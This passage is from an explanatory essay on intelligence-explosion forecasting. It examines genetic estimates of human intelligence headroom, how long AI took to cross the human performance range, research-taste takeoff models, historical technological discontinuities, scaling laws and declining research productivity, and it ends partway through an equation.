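Differences between people don't prove that intelligence is easy to improve. Cars of the same model leave the factory almost identical, but after ten years some run well and others barely start. Small faults cause the difference, and repairing all of them would only restore the car's original performance. If people differ because of small faults in their brains, von Neumann may have had very few and been close to the best that the design of the human brain allows. To find out, we would need to know how many faults the most capable people still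 have.

### Counting the variants

Hsu, a physicist who has also worked on genetics, tried to estimate this. He thinks that about 10,000 genetic variants influence intelligence, each by a tiny amount, and that the rarer version of each usually lowers it. Suppose that the rarer version turns up 10 per cent of the time. An average person then has about 1,000 harmful versions and 9,000 helpful ones. The number varies by chance from one person to the next, with a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of about

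√(0.1 × 10,000) ≈ 32

On an IQ test, one SD is 15 points. Someone with 900 harmful versions would be about 3 SD above average, which roughly one person in 740 reaches. Hsu suggests that von Neumann was at about 6 SD, or one in a billion. In this model, that takes about 810 harmful versions, so von Neumann would have had more than four-fifths as many as the average person. The chance that anyone has none is less than one in 10^457.

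Hsu calculated that a person with every helpful version would be about 100 SD above average. He took the square root of 10,000 and, for simplicity, ignored how common each variant is. If each variant has a frequency of 10 per cent, the answer is 1,000 divided by 32, or about 32 SD. That is about a third of his figure but still more than five times von Neumann's distance from the average.

The estimate of 10,000 variants is very rough. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and found about 40 extra genetic differences for each SD of difference in ability, but the random error in his method was between 50 and 100. He treats the result mainly as evidence that the number isn't much larger than 10,000. If the number is smaller, the headroom shrinks more slowly than the number does, because it depends on the square root. With 2,500 variants, the headroom would be 16 SD.

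Hsu also expected that data on about a million people would let geneticists predict a person's ability from their DNA. By 2022, researchers had data on the schooling of three million people, a rough stand-in for ability, but their best predictor explained only 12 to 16 per cent of the differences in schooling. The large studies do support his view that a great many genetic variants each have a small effect.

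### Maize, chickens and four-metre men

Plant and animal breeders have often produced traits far outside the range of the starting population. Since the end of the nineteenth century, researchers have bred one strain of maize for high oil content and another for low. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow, who reported that after more than 100 generations the strains' oil content differed by about 32 times the original population's standard deviation, and that useful variation showed no sign of running out. Part of that difference comes from the decline in the low-oil strain, so the upward gain was smaller. Hsu also gives the example of chickens. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild hen has ever reached.

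These cases show that a species can contain enough variation for selection to move it far beyond its old range. Selection can also reach limits and have harmful side effects. A hen takes about a day to form an egg, so farm hens lay at almost the maximum rate, and many of them suffer broken bones because eggshells use up so much of their calcium.

The larger doubt is whether the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up. Hsu explains why they seem to add up among ordinary people. If harmful versions are rare, any two that interact seldom occur in the same person, so most differences between people look like simple sums even if the underlying biology is complicated. But this means we can learn little from data on ordinary people about what would happen if someone had no harmful versions. For instance, two variants might damage the same process, so that correcting one gives most of the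 benefit of correcting both.

Height shows how misleading a simple sum of genetic effects can be. Hsu estimated about the same number of variants for height as for intelligence. The SD of men's height is about 7 centimetres, so a man 32 SD above average would be about 4 metres tall, and one 100 SD above average would be nearly 9. A human skeleton couldn't support such a body, because weight rises with the cube of height and the strength of bones only with the square. Brains may have a similar limit, though nobody knows where it is. Hsu's main claim is that some possible genomes would put a person as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond the average. Such a person would be 12 SD above average, which is a much shorter extrapolation and so easier to believe.

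### What the gaps between people measure

A score 12 SD above the mean is hard to interpret, because an IQ score only reflects how rare a performance is. Fewer than one person in 10^32 would reach that level, and no test could be calibrated on a population that large. Hsu's arithmetic counts helpful variants but doesn't show how much more a person with them could do.

The best evidence comes from the careers of very high scorers. In 1952 the psychologist Anne Roe published a study of 64 eminent scientists whose median scores were around 4 SD above average. A later study followed children who scored in the top 1 per cent at about age 13. Those who had scored at the level of one in 10,000 later earned more doctorates, patents and permanent university posts than those who had barely made the top 1 per cent. Hsu concludes that extra ability remains useful far above the average. This is reasonable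 evidence against a plateau within the human range, although teachers and universities probably also gave the highest scorers more help.

Differences in achievement are much larger than differences in test scores, but they are weaker evidence about brains. The physicist William Shockley pointed out in 1957 that publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a useful result and finishing the write-up. If these abilities multiply, a scientist who is 50 per cent better at each of eight of them will publish about 25 times as much, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. Some of these abilities, such as persistence, aren't intelligence.

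Fame adds to the differences between people. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how well-known scientists get most of the credit for work they share with unknown ones. Opportunity also matters. Von Neumann, for example, was a banker's son who had private tutors in mathematics.

Opportunity can even change the scores. In some countries, average IQ scores rose by as much as 2 SD during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Hsu attributes this to better nutrition and education, since American adults in 1900 had only about seven years of schooling on average. He points out that modern studies, which find that genes explain most of the variation in adult IQ, compare people who nearly all had a decent education. Raising scores through schooling was evidently quite easy over that range, but it didn't require any change to the brain's design.

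### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky bases a prediction about AI on the similarity of human brains. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, describes his argument. Most people imagine an intelligence scale on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein are widely spaced. Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein almost together, far above the chimpanzee, because human brains are so alike. An AI that climbed this scale at a steady speed would take a long time to reach the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once.

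Alexander found this very convincing until he saw data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that looks for historical evidence about the future of AI. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts reports that programs played at the level of a human beginner almost as soon as they could play at all, then took about 49 years to surpass every human. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describe similarly slow progress. AI Impacts (2020) also studied the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

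| Task | Range that AI crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than any human | about 49 years |
| Draughts | beginner to better than any human | about 38 years |
| Go | beginner to better than any human | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The human range in chess is also wide, measured by the computing power needed to cross it. Players' Elo ratings, which predict how often one will beat another, run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882. By a common rule of thumb, doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 70 points. At that rate, a program would need at least 30 doublings, or a billion times the speed, to cross that range without better software. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* therefore uses chess as evidence that AI may take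 a long time to get from ordinary human ability to Einstein's.

These histories are strong evidence against the idea that the human range is always narrow, but they are a poor test of Yudkowsky's picture. A chess champion differs from a beginner mainly through years of practice, while Yudkowsky's picture concerns the difference between two brains. Programmers also wrote the rules of chess into their programs, so the programs could skip everything that a mouse or a chimpanzee would have had to learn first.

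The answer also depends on whether one measures the progress of the field or of a single system. The field took more than 30 years to cross the human range at Go, but AlphaGo Zero crossed it in three days of training. Even the field covered the last part quickly. Alexander notes that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol within six months. The field's pace is the better guide to how long society would have between ordinary and superhuman AI, unless a new method makes the earlier history irrelevant.

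### Language models at the human level

Language models have crossed parts of the human range much faster. In 2021 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 still got many grade-school word problems wrong, even after special training. About four years later, in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A few of the teenage contestants solved all six.

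The skill that matters most for an intelligence explosion is research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models design experiments and learn from the results. They gave each model eight problems in AI research. The model proposed experiments, and a separate coding system ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and models were scored against the best human attempt. A model that reached the same result in half the expert's computing time scored 2.

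GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in 2026, scored 2.30. The score doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only eight problems, and the 95 per cent interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The acceleration also depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only final results, ignoring the time taken, the models' performance relative to the experts doubled steadily, every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because results tend to improve slowly towards the end of a run, so a slightly better method can save many hours.

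These numbers also don't show how long AI took to go from the worst human researcher to the best, because no beginners took the test. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that began with a question from AI Impacts, ran into the same problem with other tasks, since developers often test machines only against experts.

The problems also suited the models. Each had a clear score that a program could calculate quickly, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models did only about half as well or worse. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a truly new component, though none of the human ones did either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested a different part of research, choosing what to work on. Language models read a field's papers up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with what the field published in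 2026. The models were better at finding the general directions people pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches, and they fell well short of the human researchers overall. Published papers are an imperfect standard, because a whole field can overlook a good idea.

### Extending the human range to superhuman researchers

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a model that uses the differences between human researchers to estimate how quickly AI would improve after it surpassed all of them. The main quantity is research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SD higher, at 3.7. Each SD therefore multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments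 by about 1.5.

The model assumes that this continues beyond the best human, until taste begins to approach an upper limit. A system 9 SD above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's. One reader who had discussed the model with its developers said he had no idea whether that was realistic. The developers cite a survey in which taste rose by about the same factor per SD among the best researchers as among ordinary ones. The survey had only 12 respondents and couldn't cover anyone better than the best human.

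The model also requires an estimate of how many SD an AI system gains as developers improve it, which the group based on how quickly AI systems had crossed the human range on a variety of measures. The group's central values imply that taste rises by about 19 per cent with each doubling of effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Better software also gets harder to find, so research effort has to rise by about 24 per cent after each doubling of software efficiency to keep progress at the same pace.

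Since 19 is less than 24, better taste alone can't keep progress from slowing. The model calculates b, the time for each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed divided by the time for the previous one:

b = 2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

β and m are the 24 and 19 per cent expressed as doublings. A b of 1.2 means that each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. If b is below 1, the doublings speed up, which the group calls a taste-only singularity.

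The answer is very sensitive to how much better the best researchers are than the median. Putting other ratios into the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives these results:

| Taste at the 99.9th percentile (median = 1) | Rise in taste per doubling of effective compute | b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 3.7 (the model's value) | 19% | 1.2 |
| 5.3 | 24% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.8 |

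Forecasters should therefore expect acceleration if they think the best researchers are six times as good as the median, but not if they think the ratio is three. Nobody has measured the ratio well enough to show which estimate is right, partly because researchers' output reflects credit and opportunity as well as taste. When the group varied all its uncertain values together, 38 per cent of the simulations had a b below 1. Progress in the model can be fast even without a taste-only singularity, because the model also includes growth in computing power.

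Estimates made in other ways also differ. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* relies mainly on how much software has improved as research effort has grown, and gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't treat taste as a separate skill, and warns that highly superhuman taste could make progress after automation faster than its model predicts.

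Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements into the AI Futures model, starting from values that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, had chosen in August 2026. With his values, taste doubles for about every 8 points a system gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, and 51 per cent of simulations have a taste-only singularity. On *TasteVal*, taste had recently doubled every 4.6 points. Replacing his rate with that one raised the share to 88 per cent and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

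This extrapolation, which they call naive, assumes that the abilities they didn't test, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the ones they tested. It also assumes that a rate measured over less than a year, on problems that fit on one chip, will hold in large laboratories and far above the human level.

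## Do gains in technology and machine learning come steadily or in jumps?

If human-level intelligence depends on a few insights, AI could improve suddenly and cheaply once someone finds the last of them. If it depends on thousands of small advances, each one has to be found and paid for, and progress near the human level should look much like progress before it. Forecasters can't examine insights that nobody has found yet, so they look at how often other technologies have advanced in jumps and at how machine learning has improved so far.

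A change can be sudden without breaking from the earlier trend. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes discontinuous progress, which departs from the earlier curve, from progress that is very fast but continuous. If cases of a virus double every three days, for example, they follow a smooth curve but can still overwhelm a country's hospitals within weeks.

### How often technologies jump

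AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for breaks in the history of technology, with cases added until 2020. According to AI Impacts (2019), the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for graphs that looked abrupt. They then picked measurable trends, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and ended up with 38.

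They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and rises by two units a year, and five years later an invention reaches 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the invention is 95 years early. The group called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. Of 63 events that put a trend at least ten years ahead, ten caused jumps that were both large and robust.

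| Event | Trend | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached by an object | 227 |
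| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one such jump. In an average trend, the chance of one in any given year was about 0.1 per cent, and these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress. The researchers had gone looking for jumps, so they treat their figures as loose upper bounds. One forecaster avoided that problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 had made a big jump, and guessed that about four of those, or 8 per cent of the 50, would pass AI Impacts'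 stricter test.

Neither of the two AI trends in the investigation jumped ahead by as much as ten years. Ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the present era of deep learning, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, though there were just two years of earlier results to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing argument that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, but called the question open.

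### What caused the jumps

Several of the ten jumps came from thresholds. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later. Planes kept getting faster, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919. By then, after sixteen years of improvement, the first to cross did so about four times as fast as any ship. Missiles broke the same kind of record for a similar reason. An unpowered object has to be moving extremely fast to travel that far, so the first missile to cross an ocean was bound to beat every plane. Anyone comparing the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted this.

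AI could jump in the same way. Language models already read and write far faster than people. If they need a certain level of reliability to do research unsupervised, they will be able to use that speed fully only once they reach it. This kind of jump doesn't require a great insight, and the underlying abilities can improve smoothly throughout.

Other jumps had other causes. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, and the United States spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) developing them. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, was inaccurate and fired small shells. Grace suspects that engineers could have built one earlier, but perhaps nobody had wanted one. Jumps were most common in the 16 trends that measured features of products, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for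 the other 22. This fits Christiano's view that the abilities people are aiming for improve smoothly, while neglected ones may jump.

A jump on one measure can mean little in practice. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within about a month. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, finds that the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical use but then improves quickly. Grace noticed a similar pattern in the trends. Fifteen had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. If that relationship is real,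 a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Hanson's argument from citations

Hanson and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how lumpy AI progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large pieces. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence that progress is lumpy, because it discarded human knowledge of Go and played better without it. Hanson answered that one large advance shouldn't much change estimates of how large advances usually are, just as with earthquakes. Yudkowsky then asked what evidence, short of the world ending, would change Hanson's mind, and in 2018 Hanson offered a test.

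Important advances attract more citations than minor ones, so if machine learning advanced in unusually large jumps, an unusually small share of its papers should collect most of the citations. But citations seem to be distributed in much the same way in every field, and Robin Hanson expected the same of recent machine learning. He also says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that most innovation consists of many little things and a few bigger ones.

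Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, provided the main evidence that citations are distributed similarly across fields. They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and the curves for 14 fields almost coincided. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the test on 184 fields. If the claim were true, about 10 per cent of each field's papers would be in the most cited tenth overall by this measure. The share ranged from 7 per cent in crystallography to 14 per cent in the science of paper and wood. It was below 9 or above 11 per cent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone.

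Much of that difference came from papers that nobody had cited. When Waltman and colleagues left them out, 23 of 176 fields fell outside the limits, against about 14 expected by chance. The fields also differed much more when Waltman and colleagues counted citations over three years instead of ten, which makes it hard to test for a recent change in machine learning. The review *Science of science* (2022) describes a 2012 reply in which Radicchi and Castellano made nearly all the curves match by also raising each field's rescaled citations to a power chosen for that field. But that power changes how unequal the citations are. If fields need different powers, they differ in how unequal their citations are, and Hanson's argument depends on that inequality being the same across fields.

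Citations in computer science have become less equal. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) calculated the field's Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every cited paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper gets nearly all of them. It rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Lu and colleagues think it rose because researchers' attention has narrowed, since over half of the moves between the field's main branches were into AI. Researchers citing the same few papers raises the coefficient even if those papers are no bigger advances than earlier ones, so the increase doesn't necessarily show the lumpiness Hanson didn't expect.

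Hanson also considered whether citations record only a paper's rank within its field. If so, the best paper of the year might get the most citations whether it was a small improvement or a revolution, and every field would look equally lumpy. He thought this unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out. Companies also keep some of their most valuable AI research secret, so citation counts miss it. The citation data are therefore weak evidence either way, and the history of other technologies is a better reason to expect many small advances.

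### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) draws a different conclusion from the history of AI. He argues that over 70 years, general methods that use more computing power have been the most effective "by a large margin". Researchers usually assume their computing power will stay the same, so they build in what people know about a problem. This helps for a while, but computing power keeps getting cheaper, and simple methods that exploit it overtake theirs. In chess, deep search beat programs that tried to copy human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

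If Sutton is right, intelligence doesn't require thousands of separately designed parts, and better systems can come from more computing power and data. That makes further gains easier in one sense, because developers already know how to pursue them. But the lesson doesn't include an estimate of how much computing power each gain takes, so it isn't enough to determine how difficult further gains will be.

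### What a scaling law says

Language models learn by predicting text, and their loss measures how badly they do it. Researchers have found that loss falls along a predictable curve as developers use more computing power:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. E is the loss that would remain however large C became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the scale, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss, called the reducible loss, shrinks as C grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an α of 0.093 for small transformers. At that value, multiplying computing power by ten removes about 19 per cent of the reducible loss. The table starts at a reducible loss of 1.0 and lowers it in equal steps.

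| Loss above E | Computing power needed | Increase over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | – |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 times |
| 0.8 | 11 | 3.5 times |
| 0.7 | 46 | 4.2 times |
| 0.6 | 243 | 5.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1,725 | 7.1 times |

The computing power needed to halve the loss depends heavily on α. A team at DeepMind, using different text, found a value of 0.154, which would mean that halving the loss takes about 90 times the computing power instead of 1,725 times.

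Some people read this curve as showing that AI is easy to improve, because developers can get from one row to the next without a new idea and can estimate the result before they pay for it. Others read it as showing that improvement is hard, because each equal step multiplies the computing power required, which is the pattern behind the argument for k below 1. Both are correct, because the difficulty curve is almost flat when effort is measured in new ideas but very steep when it is measured in computing power.

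Which matters more depends on how fast computing power grows. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers would reach the 1,725-fold increase in a little over five years. If growth slowed to 20 per cent a year, they would need about 41 years.

The curve also doesn't show how much a given drop in loss improves a model's abilities. Grammar and common phrases make most words easy to guess, but the last small drops in loss may depend on following an argument or doing the arithmetic in a text. Those small drops could therefore add more to a model's abilities than the large early ones did.

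### Few ideas, gradual gains

Scaling laws hold the method fixed, but methods improve too. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the actual gain was only 7.9 times because their effects partly overlapped.

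The transformer differed because its advantage grew with scale. The older LSTM design needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, the switch to transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold. The first two gains make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

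This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and the experiments didn't test better training data, which may have mattered a great deal. Still, it supports the view that a few ideas produced most of the progress. It also weakens the usual inference that progress from a few ideas comes suddenly. The transformer arrived in a single paper, but developers got its benefits over several years as their budgets grew. Progress could still be sudden if a design that looks mediocre in a small test is far better at scale, because a company that finally tried it on a large budget would get most of the gain at once.

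### The record since 2023

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI calculated that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The score has kept rising at roughly that pace since.

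METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, or how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and others have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

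METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it could only say that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down later in 2026.

Both records show a faster rate from 2024, but neither shows a large jump like those AI Impacts lists. This is weaker evidence for smooth progress than it seems, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which makes them almost impossible to find in a fast-moving field. The first nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives. Explosives had improved only fourfold in the previous thousand years, so this counted as a jump of about 7,000 years. If METR's time horizon had risen 2,250-fold overnight when it was doubling every 196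 days, the jump would have been about six years, too small for AI Impacts to count.

### How the choice of unit changes the shape

A hypothetical AI system works through tasks step by step and fails if it gets any step wrong. Each year, its developers halve its error rate.

| Year | Steps it gets right | Success on a 50-step task | Longest task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 2% | 8 steps |
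| 2 | 96% | 13% | 17 steps |
| 3 | 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 4 | 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 5 | 99.5% | 78% | 138 steps |

The three columns describe the same system, but each shows a different pattern of progress. Accuracy on single steps rises by less each year, which looks like diminishing returns. Success on the 50-step task rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then begins to level off. Someone who tested the system only in years 1 and 4 would report a sudden new ability. The length of task the system can handle grows exponentially.

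Real data show the same effect. MIT Sloan reports research in which the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60 per cent to over 70 per cent between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate was halving only every 2.2 to 2.8 years, but success fell by just six or seven percentage points when tasks became ten times as long. If that held for longer tasks too, a gain of ten points would let the models keep their old success rate on tasks roughly 35 times as long.

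Efficiency similarly depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of these models with the same design but increasingly large budgets. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at two.

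Even with the right unit, a chart of progress wouldn't show how quickly improvement gets harder, because the inputs have been growing too. If the owners of a mine double the workforce every year and get the same amount of ore, the ore is becoming much harder to extract, but a chart of output alone would show a flat line. The Epoch index has risen steadily while training budgets have multiplied. If computing power explained the whole rise, gaining 15 points a year with a 4.1-fold annual increase in computing power would mean that each point needed about 10 per cent more computing power than the last. If better ideas explained most of it, the computing power needed for each point could be rising much more slowly. Researchers, data and money have also increased, so the chart fits either explanation. Separating them requires comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of its results,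 as economists do when they estimate r.

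## What the history of research says about rising difficulty

Economists have compared the growth of research effort with the growth of its results for computer chips, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. They have nearly always found that it takes more and more research to keep a technology improving at the same percentage rate. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion conclude that progress would soon slow down even if AI systems were designing better AI systems. But AI systems could also do more research as they improved, so the outcome depends on whether research effort would grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

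### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers used to raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year and it now takes 400, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level. Companies usually report research spending instead of headcounts, so Bloom and colleagues divided spending by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of skilled workers the money could have hired. This also gives less weight to weaker researchers who join as a field expands, because they earn less.

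The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35 per cent a year. By 2014 the industry was using 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep up that rate, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year. The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. It is 8-fold counting only the share of each company's research that its patents link to semiconductors, and about 350-fold counting only Intel and AMD. The 350-fold figure exaggerates the trend, because Intel did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971 and grew enormously afterwards.

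Bloom and colleagues compared yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat with spending on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year, which halves it every 14 years. They found that productivity declined similarly in research on cancer and heart disease, and that it fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies they studied.

Even if each technology runs into diminishing returns, new ones could keep the whole economy growing, as electricity did after steam. Bloom and colleagues tested this with figures for the whole United States. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. New fields evidently haven't appeared fast enough to make up for diminishing returns in old ones.

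One objection is that constant percentage growth is a strange standard for deciding whether something has become harder. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after about 25 doublings, chips are some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did. The number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Their measure is still the useful one here, because an intelligence explosion requires percentage growth to speed up.

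Researchers agree more about what the data show than about the cause. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable consensus about the data despite an intense debate, but Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* rejects the usual interpretation. Good ideas may be running out, but researchers may also be duplicating more of each other's work, or companies may have become worse at using discoveries. These explanations have different implications for AI because only the first describes a property of the problems themselves.

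### Thorstad's fishing pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. The fish near the surface are easily fooled and get caught first, which leaves deeper, warier fish that take longer to catch. He cites the American drug industry, which won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

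AI researchers might avoid one cause of this decline, because they could master a large body of knowledge more easily than people can. Thorstad accepts this, but replies that easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research. Even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement. He therefore thinks predicting sustained acceleration requires much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

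His reply gives good reason to expect that a fixed number of AI researchers would make slower and slower percentage gains. But in an intelligence explosion, every improvement also brings more or better researchers, so progress may keep speeding up, at least for a while, even as further improvements get harder to find. Thorstad notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include declining research productivity. To refute them, he would need to show that it declines fast enough to outweigh the growth in research effort.

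Raw comparisons of spending and progress in AI can't show this either. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reports that annual AI research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He takes this as evidence of diminishing returns. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit, even if the models were improving as fast as ever.

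### When growth accelerates

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation to compare the growth of the research workforce with the rising difficulty of research:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work it can do on a given number of chips. R is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. λ describes how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, some of the extra effort goes into duplicating what others are doing. β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its role clearer, because the left side becomes the growth rate:

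(dA/dt)/A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

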